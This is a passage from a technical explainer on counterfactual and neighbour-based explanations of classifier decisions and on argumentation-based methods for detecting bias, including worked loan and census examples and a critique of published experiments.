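The test takes less work and gives a clearer answer when the two people differ in fewer ways, so a good starting point is the most similar person whom the classifier accepted. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar past ones, call this person the *nearest unlike neighbour*. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) cites a 1995 article by B. V. Dasarathy that used such neighbours to estimate how confident to be in a decision. Someone with a very close unlike neighbour is probably near the classifier's decision boundary.

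"Unlike" can refer to the classifier's prediction or to what actually happened. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the neighbour as the closest training record with a different prediction, while *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the closest one with a different recorded label. These can be different people, since someone the classifier would reject may have repaid their loan. An applicant who copied all of that person's values would still be rejected, so an explanation of the classifier's decision should use the prediction.

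Real neighbours often differ from the person in too many ways to be useful. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates this with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The app puts an 80 kg man over the limit after six units in an hour on an empty stomach. A man with the same record except that he drank over an hour and a half is under the limit, which suggests waiting half an hour. A woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal is also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four attributes, and it isn't clear which of them he should attend to.

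Keane and Smyth count a neighbour as good if the neighbour differs from the person in at most two attributes. They compared every pair of cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets. In 19 of them, fewer than 1 percent of pairs were good. In the two credit datasets, about 99.9 percent of pairs differed in five or more attributes.

These figures overstate the shortage, because a person needs only one good neighbour and most of the pairs are between people nobody would compare. The count also treats incomes of $30,000 and $30,001 as different. Even when Keane and Smyth ignored differences of 1 or 2 percent, though, only about 11 percent of the cases in five datasets had a good neighbour.

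When a person has no good neighbour, the algorithm borrows a difference from another pair. Suppose this is true of a 70 kg man who is over the limit. The algorithm finds the most similar case that has a good neighbour, here the 80 kg man, whose good neighbour differs only in drinking time. It changes the 70 kg man's drinking time to that neighbour's, an hour and a half, leaves the rest of his record alone and queries the classifier. If the classifier still puts him over the limit, the algorithm tries the drinking times of the people most similar to him who were under it. Borrowing alone provided good explanations for just over 40 percent of cases, and trying further values raised this to almost 94 percent. The resulting records are partly invented and may not match any real person.

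The limit of two attributes is a guess about what people find helpful. Keane and Smyth base it on experiments in which people learned new categories more easily from examples that differed in a single feature. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the idea on explanations of this kind.

### DisCERN

Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021), in *DisCERN*, developed an algorithm that makes the copying test practical for records with many attributes. It has three steps:

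1. **Find the nearest unlike neighbour.** The algorithm uses ordinary straight-line distance.
2. **Rank the attributes by relevance.** The scores come from one of two existing tools. LIME queries the classifier on many slightly altered records and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when an attribute joins different combinations of the others. Either tool can score the attributes for the rejected person or for the neighbour, which gives four possible rankings.
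3. **Copy the neighbour's values in that order.** The algorithm skips attributes that already match, queries the classifier after each copy and stops when the decision reverses.

It always finds an answer, because copying everything turns the person's record into the neighbour's.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee the minimum set of changes, although Wiratunga and colleagues describe its result that way. Suppose it ranks Eli's attributes in the order employer, age, hours, copies them in that order, and the decision reverses only after the third. It reports all three, although changing the age contributed nothing. A final pass would remove age from the list, because restoring it to 34 leaves the loan approved.

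NICE, an algorithm by Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), copies the neighbour's attributes one at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining attribute and keeps the one that moves the classifier's score furthest towards acceptance. In the example, it would copy hours and employer and leave age unchanged. For fourteen differing attributes, it needs at most 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 trials. However, it needs the classifier's score. If the bank reveals only yes or no, copying any single attribute in the example still gives a no, so NICE can't tell which one to keep. It can also miss a smaller set of attributes that would change the decision, because it picks the best attribute at each step without looking ahead.

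Wiratunga and colleagues tested DisCERN on five datasets, using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). They compared it with copying in random order and with DiCE, a widely used method that uses optimisation to construct synthetic records. The table gives the average number of attributes each method changed, with the range across DisCERN's four rankings.

| Dataset | Random order | DisCERN | DiCE |
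|---|---|---|---|
| Students' use of course materials | 21.62 | 7.69–8.61 | 10.21 |
| Loans | 21.91 | 5.51–6.93 | 2.59 |
| Blood alcohol | 2.16 | 2.11–2.15 | 2.53 |
| Adult | 2.92 | 2.59–2.70 | 2.95 |
| Credit cards | 3.18 | 2.42–2.50 | 2.81 |

The ranking made a large difference in the student and loan data, which have 95 and 77 attributes. On Adult, it reduced the average number of changes by about a third of one change. DisCERN changed fewer attributes than DiCE on every dataset except loans, where it changed at least twice as many.

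DisCERN also made smaller changes than DiCE. Wiratunga and colleagues scored the size of each change from 0 to 1, as Gower's distance does. On the Adult dataset, the average was 0.85 for DiCE and 0.33 to 0.36 for DisCERN. But random copying scored 0.35, so the smaller changes seem to come from starting with a similar real person rather than from the ranking.

It is hard to tell how far these results generalise. The student dataset has only 74 people, and no users judged the explanations. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, built a shared benchmark because studies in this field use different data splits, classifiers and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

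The sample explanations are more revealing than the averages. In the blood-alcohol data, DisCERN's explanation for one 80 kg person is that they would be under the limit if they weighed 81 kg and had eaten 92 minutes ago instead of 90. This is excellent by the usual measures because it makes just two tiny changes, but it shows only that the person is very close to the limit. In the loan data, one applicant would succeed with no "recoveries" and a larger last payment. No applicant could act on this, because recoveries are sums a lender collects after a borrower has defaulted. The explanation is still very useful to anyone checking the classifier, because it suggests that the classifier was using information from after the loan had gone wrong, which may be why it was 97 percent accurate.

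### Synthetic counterfactual explanations

An explanation can start from a hypothetical person instead of a real one. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes statements such as "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". Such a *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to someone's attributes that would have reversed the decision, with everything else held constant. A structural counterfactual uses a causal model to estimate how that change would have affected the person's other attributes.

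To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues search for the record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's actual record, f is the classifier's score and y′ is the score they want. The first term penalises missing that score and the second penalises moving far from the actual record. They raise λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance d is the sum of the gaps on each attribute, with each gap divided by the attribute's *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance between people's values in the data and the median value. If half of the people are within five points of the median test score, a change of five points adds 1 to d. Adding the gaps without squaring them tends to concentrate the change in a few attributes, because d stays smallest when the search changes whichever attribute shifts the score most per unit of distance. If the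 gaps are squared, small changes add almost nothing to d, so the search spreads them over every attribute.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They looked for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With squared, unscaled gaps, the search gave one Black student a race of −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the scaled distance, the Black student's counterfactual was sensible. It kept the grade average at 3.3, raised the LSAT score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the student's race from Black to white. The change in race is evidence that the network's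 prediction depended on race.

The main argument for starting from real people is that a real neighbour can't have an impossible value, such as a grade average of 8.4, and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* prefers them for this reason. But copying values from one real record into another weakens this advantage, because the combined record may describe nobody. For example, records in Adult include both sex and a relationship entry such as "wife". Copying "male" from a neighbour into a married woman's record produces a man listed as a wife. The classifier will return a decision, but its training data probably contained no such record, so the decision is a poor guide to how it classifies men.

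Making an explanation sparser can therefore make it less plausible. The neighbour's intact record describes a real person, who may differ from the rejected person in ten ways. Copying only two of the neighbour's values into the rejected person's record gives a shorter explanation, but the mixed record may not describe a realistic person. Brughmans and colleagues found this trade-off across 40 datasets. One version of NICE handles it by favouring copied values that keep the mixed record similar to the training data, which makes the explanation longer.

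Relying on real neighbours also favours common patterns and can miss rare but valid alternatives, a drawback that *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) describes for time-series classifiers. If nobody in the reference pool combined a low income with a small loan, real neighbours couldn't show that asking for a smaller loan would have worked, but a synthetic search could.

A person may be unable to make even a plausible change. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, give the example of advice to obtain a master's degree without getting any older. They also note that only some applicants could increase their income by $10,000. These objections count against using a counterfactual explanation as advice. They matter much less if the purpose is to find out what the decision depended on. Being two years older was just as impossible for the queried individual,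 but that counterfactual still shows that the classifier used age.

Advice can also become outdated if the bank retrains its classifier. An applicant may spend a year making the recommended change and then be rejected again. Ferrario and Loi argue that this would damage trust in lenders. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that organisations could promise to honour a counterfactual explanation for a fixed period.

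### Several equally good answers

Ana's record shows that the queried individual would have got the loan at 36. Eli's shows that a 45-hour week in local government would have been enough at 34. Both statements are true. If we choose the nearer neighbour, we get Ana, but her being nearer doesn't mean that age influenced the decision more than hours and employer did.

Synthetic methods have the same problem. Wachter and colleagues' search can end at different records depending on where it starts. They treat this as a benefit because several varied explanations are often more useful to an applicant than the closest one alone, since someone who can't change jobs may be able to change something else.

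It helps someone looking for discrimination less. If a rejection depended on both income and race, an explanation can mention only income and still be accurate, and whoever picks the explanation decides whether race appears in it. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations of this kind, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). An investigator should therefore ask for every small set of changes that reverses the decision, not just the closest, and run the queries independently if possible.

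### When the classifier itself uses nearest neighbours

A *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* gives each new person the majority decision among the k most similar past cases. Anyone can look at the cases that determined a decision, but when there are hundreds of attributes, those cases don't show which attributes were responsible. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, worked out how much computation it takes to identify those attributes.

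Besides counterfactual explanations, they study *sufficient reasons*. A sufficient reason is a set of attributes whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the rest of the person's record contains. To adapt one of their examples to loans, suppose a lender accepts only people who have a guarantor and also have either savings or a degree, and it rejects an applicant who has none of these. Lacking a guarantor is a sufficient reason for the rejection, and so is lacking both savings and a degree. Both reasons are *minimal*, because neither would still be sufficient with an attribute removed. Only the lack of a guarantor is *minimum*, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer attributes.

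The same applicant has two equally short counterfactual explanations, a guarantor plus savings or a guarantor plus a degree. Finding a guarantor would not be enough to get the applicant accepted, even though lacking one was enough for rejection. "You were rejected because you had no guarantor" therefore correctly gives a sufficient reason, but it would mislead an applicant who took it as advice.

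Sufficient reasons are usually longer than counterfactual explanations. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compared the two on 21 datasets, using classifiers built from decision trees. Sufficient reasons contained nine attributes on average, while the counterfactual explanations changed about two.

How hard it is to find each kind of explanation depends on the distance and on k. In the next table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's size. "Hard" means the problem is NP-hard or similarly difficult, so no known algorithm is fast on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Barceló and colleagues consider only odd values of k, which avoids tied votes.

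| What to find | Straight-line distance | Sum of gaps | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual explanation | Fast for any fixed k | Hard | Hard |
| A minimal sufficient reason | Fast for any fixed k | Fast if k = 1, hard if k ≥ 3 | Fast if k = 1, hard if k ≥ 3 |
| A minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two past cases form a flat surface. The region where the classifier accepts people therefore consists of flat-sided pieces, and standard methods can find the nearest point in each. The number of pieces grows steeply with k, so the search may still be slow for large neighbourhoods. With the sum of gaps, the surfaces have bends, so this approach fails. Gower's distance on numerical attributes is a scaled sum of gaps, so it is also one of the harder cases.

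Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard under every distance in the table. Barceló and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to choose the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end, which is a well-known hard problem.

For k = 1, with Hamming distance or the sum of gaps, their fast algorithm is a version of the copying test. To check whether some attributes guarantee a rejection, it keeps the person's values on those attributes and copies the rest from each accepted case in turn. If the classifier rejects all the mixed records, it will reject every possible record that keeps those values. For other classifiers the copying test gives no such guarantee, because a record unlike any in the pool might still be accepted.

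The search is hard in the worst case, but typical cases can be manageable. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers on a laptop to find counterfactual explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of attributes and around a thousand past cases. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 would make the classifier classify it as a 9. These experiments all used k = 1, on images and random data, so they don't show how long the search would take for larger neighbourhoods or for records of people.

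## Weighing the differences across several neighbours

A single accepted neighbour often leaves several possible reasons for a rejection, as when Eli differed in age, hours and employer. The copying test can separate these reasons, but only for someone who can query the classifier with altered records. Waller and colleagues try to separate them by comparing several neighbours at once, using only the decisions on real people. If a rejected person's accepted neighbours vary in employer and education but all differ from that person in race, race looks like a better candidate than the other two. Their method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, turns this idea into a calculation on a graph.

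### Building the graph

An *argumentation framework* is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks of one argument on another. Phan Minh Dung introduced the basic version in 1995 as a way to work out which claims in a dispute remain acceptable after all the objections. Waller and colleagues use a later version, in which arguments and attacks carry numbers between 0 and 1. Their method has five steps:

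1. **Find the neighbours.** The investigator sorts numbers such as age into bands and takes the k people at the smallest Hamming distance.
2. **List the arguments.** Each attribute-value pair that the queried individual or a neighbour has becomes one argument, with an initial weight of 1.
3. **Draw the attacks.** Whenever an accepted neighbour differs from the queried individual on an attribute, all of that neighbour's pairs attack the queried individual's value for it.
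4. **Set the strength of each attack.** The strength is the number of neighbours who have the attacking pair and also differ from the queried individual on the attacked attribute, divided by k.
5. **Compute the final weights.** The queried individual's value with the lowest final weight is the reason for the rejection. If several values tie for lowest, all of them are reasons.

Each of the queried individual's pairs can be read as a claim that its value was no obstacle to acceptance. Each accepted neighbour with a different value counts against that claim. The claim with the most against it is the weakest argument, so its value is the reason for the negative decision.

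Waller and colleagues have every pair attack because a rejection might result from a combination of values, so a neighbour's education can attack someone's employer. The final answer is still a list of single pairs, and the method fails on a classifier that discriminates only against a combination.

The weights come from a formula called the *weighted h-Categorizer*. Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, trace it to a 2017 paper by Amgoud and colleagues, and a later extension added the strengths of attacks. Write sₙ(a) for the weight of argument a in round n, and π(b, a) for the strength of b's attack on a. Every weight is 1 in the first round, and after that

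sₙ₊₁(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ π(b, a) · sₙ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the attackers of a. An attack does more damage if it is strong or if the attacker itself has a high weight. The calculation needs several rounds because two arguments can attack each other. It always converges, and Waller and colleagues stop when no weight changes by as much as 0.01.

### The six people from the census survey

In the table of six people from the Adult dataset, the rejected worker is Black, has a bachelor's degree and works for local government. Two of the five neighbours, A and D, work in the private sector, so the pair (employer, private) attacks the worker's employer with strength 2/5. Of these two, only A has a bachelor's degree, so (education, Bachelors) attacks the worker's employer with strength 1/5. The same counting gives the other attacks.

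| Attacking value | On local government | On bachelor's degree | On Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Local government | – | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| High school | – | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1/5 | – | 2/5 |
| Master's degree | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| White | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Total | 6/5 | 9/5 | 15/5 |

In the second round, every attacker still has a weight of 1, so the weight of (race, Black) falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The weights of the worker's employer and education fall to 0.45 and 0.36.

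These two values are also attackers. Their attacks are now weaker, so the next round raises all three weights slightly. For race, the attack from local government now counts as 3/5 × 0.45 instead of 3/5, and the attack from the bachelor's degree counts as 2/5 × 0.36 instead of 2/5.

| Round | Local government | Bachelor's degree | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
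| 3 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The weights settle by the fourth round. Being Black has the lowest weight, so the method gives race as the reason, as Waller and colleagues expected from the table.

### How much the graph adds to a count

Two of the accepted neighbours differ from the worker in employer, three in education and five in race. These counts give the same ranking as the graph, and most of the calculation just restates them. Each neighbour who differs on an attribute attacks it with all of their pairs. With three attributes, each such neighbour adds 3/5 to the total attack, so the totals in the first table are 6/5, 9/5 and 15/5. When all the neighbours were accepted, the weights in the second round depend only on these totals.

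Later rounds can change the ranking because they give more influence to neighbours who differ more from the queried individual. A neighbour's pairs that the queried individual lacks keep their full weight of 1, while the pairs they share may lose weight. Neighbour C, who differs from the worker only in race, adds (1 + 0.48 + 0.39)/5 = 0.37 to the attack on race. Neighbour D, who differs in everything, adds 3/5 = 0.60.

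This is backwards, because C is the best evidence in the table that race mattered, while D's acceptance could be due to any of the three attributes or a combination of them.

This effect can change which attributes the explanation includes. Suppose a classifier uses only age, hours and employer, and a rejected applicant has two neighbours, both accepted. One differs from the applicant only in age, so a different age would have been enough for acceptance. The other is the same age but differs in hours and employer, which shows only that changing both would have been enough. A plain count gives a three-way tie, since one neighbour differs on each attribute. In the graph, age has a final weight of 0.51 and hours and employer have 0.44 each, so the explanation includes hours and employer but not age.

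Waller and colleagues also ran their experiments with a different weighting formula, the quadratic energy model, and it picked the same weakest values for every person. They rightly cite this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the results depend little on the exact formula and almost entirely on the pattern of differences among the neighbours. A bank could therefore tell the applicant the counts ("all five of the similar people we accepted were white, and three had a different education"), which are easier to understand than a weight of 0.29.

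### What the three propositions guarantee

Waller and colleagues prove three facts about the final weights:

1. Only the queried individual's own values can end with a weight below 1. The method therefore never gives a neighbour's value as the reason.
2. If all the neighbours received the same decision as the queried individual, every weight stays at 1 and no value stands out.
3. Suppose everyone in the neighbourhood matches on every attribute except one, and all the accepted neighbours differ from the queried individual on that one. Then the queried individual's value for it has the lowest weight, and all other weights stay at 1.

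Attacks come only from accepted neighbours and target only the queried individual's values, so a value that no accepted neighbour contradicts keeps its initial weight.

Only the third proposition is about finding the right reason, and it covers a case that doesn't need a graph, because one accepted neighbour like Ana is enough to identify the reason. The method was designed for the harder case, where the neighbours differ in several ways at once. None of the propositions guarantees a correct answer in that case, even for the six-person table.

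### Results on Adult and Bank Marketing

For the main experiments, Waller and colleagues took both the queried individuals and their neighbours from the 20 percent of each dataset held out from training. On Adult, they dropped two of the fourteen attributes, a survey weight and a duplicate measure of education. Their logistic regression was 85 percent accurate and rejected 7,252 of the 9,045 people in the test data. With k = 5, computing the weights for all of them took under two minutes on a laptop.

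About 70 percent of the rejected people had only rejected neighbours, so the method gave no reason for their rejection. For the remaining roughly 2,200 people, being female was among the weakest values in 595 cases and being male in 130. Being Black was among the weakest in 245 cases and being white in 86. Waller and colleagues point out that women and most non-white groups in the Adult dataset also have low incomes more often, and they take this agreement as support for the method.

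Raw counts are hard to interpret when one group is nine times the size of another. The next table divides each count by the number of people from that group in the test data, estimated as a fifth of the group's total.

| Group | People in test data | Times named | Share of group named | Low income in full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,940 | 595 | 20% | 89% |
| Men | 6,110 | 130 | 2% | 69% |
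| White | 7,780 | 86 | 1% | 74% |
| Black | 850 | 245 | 29% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 260 | 64 | 25% | 72% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 90 | 28 | 32% | 88% |
| Other | 70 | 21 | 30% | 87% |

Adjusting for group size makes the gaps far larger. The method flagged race for 29 percent of Black people in the test data but only 1 percent of white people. The larger gaps aren't necessarily stronger evidence of bias, because the figure for Asian people and Pacific Islanders is almost as high, at 25 percent, even though they have low incomes slightly less often than white people do.

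Group size can explain this pattern without any bias in the classifier. About 91 percent of high earners in Adult are white. If a classifier ignored race and accepted roughly those people, most accepted neighbours of a rejected Asian person would still be white, so the attack on race would be strong whatever the reason for the rejection. Most accepted neighbours of a rejected white person would also be white, so race would rarely appear in the explanation. Anyone with an unusual value for an attribute differs from most accepted people on it because they differ from most people on it.

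The classifier may also have been biased, penalising Asian people relative to white people with the same education and occupation. The overall income figures wouldn't show this. Waller and colleagues could have checked by reading the weights of their logistic regression, or by training a second classifier without race and seeing how often the method still named race. They report neither check, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between groups comes from the classifier and how much from the number of people in each group.

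The Bank Marketing results follow the same pattern. The classifier rejected 1,253 people, and only 21 percent of them had no accepted neighbour, because rejection was much rarer in this dataset. The method cited an age under 25 or over 60 in 112 cases and an age in between in 14. The first group makes up only 4 percent of the data, so the method cited age for 28 percent of that group and 0.2 percent of the other. People in the smaller group had the negative label about three times as often, which is far too little to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

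For marital status, the method named being married in 59 cases, single in 68 and divorced in 51. Waller and colleagues see no significant difference between these counts, or in how often the three groups have the negative label. Relative to group size, the method named marital status for about 1 percent of married people, 3 percent of single people and 5 percent of divorced people. Single people had the negative label most often, at 15 percent, compared with 12 percent of divorced people and 10 percent of married people. The method therefore named marital status at a higher rate in smaller groups, and this ranking doesn't match how often each group has the negative label.

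The paper gives the classifier's accuracy in this experiment as 72 percent, which is worse than the 88 percent it would get by always predicting that a customer won't subscribe. The accuracy also doesn't fit the number of rejections. If the test data contain the usual share of subscribers, a classifier that rejected 1,253 people would be right at least 74 percent of the time even if every rejection was a mistake. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

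Ayoobi and colleagues later ran the method on 1,000 people from the COMPAS data, with 200 neighbours for each. It identified being Hispanic 26 times and being African-American twice. The group-size explanation predicts this pattern, because African-Americans are about half of the people in these data and Hispanic people less than a tenth. In one case where the method identified being Hispanic, the classifier had accepted 60 percent of the Hispanic people in the neighbourhood and 34 percent of everyone else, so it is hard to see how being Hispanic could have been the main obstacle.

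Waller and colleagues suggest that future versions could set an argument's initial weight based on how common its value is, instead of always using 1. That might correct for group size. A simpler correction would be to compare the number of accepted neighbours who differ on an attribute with the number expected from the reference pool. If 91 percent of accepted people are white, it is not very surprising that all five accepted neighbours are white.

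Ties also make individual results less certain. Hamming distance takes only whole-number values, so many people will often tie for fifth place, and Waller and colleagues choose among them arbitrarily. A different choice could produce a different reason. The weights can also tie, because the method rounds them to two decimal places. The 595 cases include women for whom being female tied with other values, and Waller and colleagues don't report for how many of them being female was the only reason.

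### The planted bias

Since nobody knows the true reasons in these datasets, Waller and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They gave each person in the Adult test data a new attribute, set to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. They then replaced the classifier with a rule that accepts everyone with a 1 and rejects everyone with a 0, so the value 0 is the reason for every rejection.

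With five neighbours, the method found this reason for 56.4 percent of the rejected people. For the other 43.6 percent it found no reason, because all five neighbours also had a 0. With ten neighbours it found the reason for 76.8 percent, and with fifteen for 85.3 percent.

These misses are surprisingly common. The value was random, so it was unrelated to anything else about a person. If it had played no part in choosing the neighbours, each neighbour would have had an even chance of sharing the rejected person's 0, and all five would have shared it in about 3 percent of cases. With ten neighbours, the method should have missed about one person in a thousand.

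The likely explanation is that the planted attribute was part of the distance. Waller and colleagues define the distance as a sum over all the attributes, and the planted one had to be one of them to appear in the graph. Waller's summary of the method in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) also describes a Hamming distance "considering all attributes". Someone with a 1 was therefore one step further from the rejected person than an otherwise identical person with a 0, so the nearest neighbours were mostly people with a 0, whom the classifier had also rejected. The miss rates are about what we would expect if each neighbour had an 85 to 88 percent chance of sharing the rejected person's value, instead of 50 percent.

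Most of the misses were avoidable, although Waller and colleagues attribute them to the limits of individual fairness. If they had left the planted attribute out of the distance and kept it in the graph, the method should have needed only five neighbours to find the reason for about 97 percent of people.

The same applies to the main experiments, where the distance included race and sex. This may be why some people had only rejected neighbours. The method could therefore have identified protected attributes too often for people with accepted neighbours and too rarely for everyone else.

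The method found the planted reason for every person with at least one accepted neighbour, but simply counting the accepted neighbours who differ on each attribute would have worked equally well. The rule accepts only people with a 1 on the planted attribute, so every accepted neighbour differs from the rejected person on that attribute, and no other attribute can have a higher count.

A harder test would use a classifier that ignores race, in a neighbourhood where everyone accepted happens to be of a different race from the person rejected. The method would then have to identify which differences affected the decision. The experiment couldn't show whether the method can do this, because the planted attribute was always the difference that mattered.

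Ayoobi and colleagues tested the method on three more classifiers with planted biases. One discriminated only against a combination of attributes, and the method found none of the cases. For the classifier that rejects every woman, using more neighbours improved detection, from 87 percent of the cases with 10 neighbours to all of them with 100. Another classifier added a bias only for women whose neighbourhoods already showed one. In that test, using more neighbours reduced detection from 46 percent of the cases with 40 neighbours to 22 percent with 200. A larger neighbourhood includes people who differ from the woman in more ways, so another attribute probably overtook sex as the most common difference.

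### A rejection blamed on the wrong attribute

This invented case meets the conditions of the harder test. A classifier accepts everyone with a master's degree and rejects everyone else, regardless of employer or race. It rejects a Black applicant with a bachelor's degree and a local-government job, whose five nearest neighbours are all white.

| Person | Employer | Education | Race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
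| Queried individual | Local government | Bachelor's degree | Black | − |
| Neighbour 1 | Local government | Master's degree | White | + |
| Neighbour 2 | Private | Master's degree | White | + |
| Neighbour 3 | Local government | Bachelor's degree | White | − |
| Neighbour 4 | Private | Bachelor's degree | White | − |
| Neighbour 5 | Local government | High school | White | − |

The applicant was rejected for lacking a master's degree. In the table, both accepted neighbours have one and none of the rejected neighbours do. Neighbour 3 also shows that race made no difference, because this person is white, has the same employer and education as the applicant, and was still rejected.

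Only neighbours 1 and 2 were accepted, so only their values attack. Both differ from the applicant in education and race, and neighbour 2 also differs in employer. Step 4 of the method calculates each attack's strength by counting all neighbours, accepted or rejected, who have the attacking pair and differ from the applicant on the attacked attribute. All five neighbours are white and the applicant is Black, so being white attacks being Black with strength 5/5, even though the classifier rejected three of the five.

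| Attacking value | On local government | On bachelor's degree | On Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Local government | – | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Master's degree | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| White | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Final weight | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Race has the lowest weight, so the method gives the applicant's race as the reason for the rejection, even though the classifier never used race. The rejected white neighbours should have counted against this explanation, but they strengthened it.

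Waller and colleagues give the same definition of attack strength in the conference paper and the preprint, and Waller repeats it in the handbook of Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, so it isn't a misprint in one version. The problem can't show up in Waller and colleagues' worked example because all five neighbours were accepted.

Their experiments may have used a different rule, however. Under the printed definition, the planted attribute wouldn't always have come out weakest. If someone was born in a country that none of their neighbours come from, and only one neighbour had a 1 for the planted attribute, the attack on that attribute would have been weak. The four rejected neighbours would have strengthened the attack on country of birth, so the method would have named that instead. This should have happened many times among thousands of people, yet Waller and colleagues report no exceptions.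 Their code probably counted only accepted neighbours.

With that correction, the weights in the invented case are 0.63 for employer and 0.47 for both education and race. The method no longer gives the wrong answer, but it still can't identify the right one, because both accepted neighbours differ from the applicant in education and race, so the two attributes receive the same attacks. If there is only one accepted neighbour, every attribute on which that neighbour differs will tie. This must have been common on Adult, where the classifier rejected four people in five, so some of the 595 women and 245 Black people may have had several unrelated "reasons" with equal weight.

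The correction fails to break the tie because it discards the rejected neighbours, and only they distinguish the two explanations. If an attribute explains the decision, the applicant should differ in it more often from accepted neighbours than from rejected ones. In the invented case, both accepted neighbours and all three rejected ones differ from the applicant in race. Both accepted neighbours also differ in education, but only one rejected neighbour does. Taking the proportion of accepted neighbours who differ and subtracting the proportion of rejected neighbours who do gives 0 for race, 0.17 for employer and 0.67 for education, so education correctly scores highest.

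This subtraction would also reduce the effect of group size. Someone from a small group differs in race from most accepted neighbours and from most rejected ones, so the two proportions largely cancel. Subtraction can't help when there are no rejected neighbours to compare, as in the original six-person table. An investigator who can query the classifier can check more directly with the copying test. The classifier would still reject the applicant if only their race were changed to white.

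## Comparing groups within a neighbourhood, and reasons that combine attributes

ABIDE, a method that Ayoobi and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, counts everyone in the neighbourhood, whereas Waller and colleagues' method makes no good use of the neighbours whom the classifier rejected. The investigator names a protected attribute, such as race, and a group to check, such as Black people. ABIDE then compares that group's acceptance rate with the rate for everyone else in the neighbourhood.

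### Local bias

The *local bias* against a group g in a neighbourhood is

P(accepted | not in g) − P(accepted | in g),

where both rates cover only the people in that neighbourhood. If the classifier accepted 80 percent of the men near a rejected woman and 40 percent of the women, the local bias against women is 0.4.

Comparing groups within a neighbourhood applies statistical parity to similar people. Across a whole population, men and women may get different results because they have different jobs or qualifications. Neighbours are supposed to be similar, so a gap between men and women in the same neighbourhood is harder to attribute to such differences. Situation testing uses the same idea, though it usually draws separate neighbours from each group.

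Local bias is also close to the subtraction between accepted and rejected neighbours that gave the right answer in the invented master's-degree case. If Black people make up a smaller share of the accepted neighbours than of the rejected ones, their acceptance rate must be lower than that of the other neighbours, so the two comparisons always agree in direction.

A gap still doesn't show that the classifier used race. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone with a master's degree and nobody else, and a neighbourhood has 50 white and 50 Black people. If 20 of the white people and 10 of the Black people have the degree, the local bias against Black people is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the two rates don't show that education explains it. The gap would shrink in a smaller neighbourhood of people with similar education. But small neighbourhoods often contain few members of one group, so ABIDE needs large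 ones, and Ayoobi and colleagues used up to 200 people. The usual COMPAS file covers about 7,200 defendants. If they held back a fifth of them for testing, 200 people would be about a seventh of the pool, which is a large share to call similar.

### From two rates to an argument graph

ABIDE represents the comparison as an argumentation framework with supports as well as attacks. Two arguments represent the acceptance rates of the protected group and of everyone else, and each has a strength equal to its rate. Two more arguments, that the protected group is disadvantaged and that it is advantaged, start with a strength of 0. A high acceptance rate for everyone else supports the argument for disadvantage and attacks the one for advantage, and a high rate for the protected group does the reverse.

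A rule called DF-QuAD computes the final strengths. For a claim that starts at 0, it subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results, does the same for the supporters, and subtracts the second product from the first. A negative result becomes 0. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the claim of disadvantage gets (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The claim of advantage gets (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.4, so its strength is 0.

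Ayoobi and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD the strength of the disadvantage always equals the local bias. They also prove, for a wider class of rules, that at most one of the two claims can end with a strength above 0, and that both end at 0 when the rates are equal. These properties are sensible, but plain subtraction has them too, so the graph is useful only when someone objects to the neighbourhood.

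### Objections to the neighbourhood

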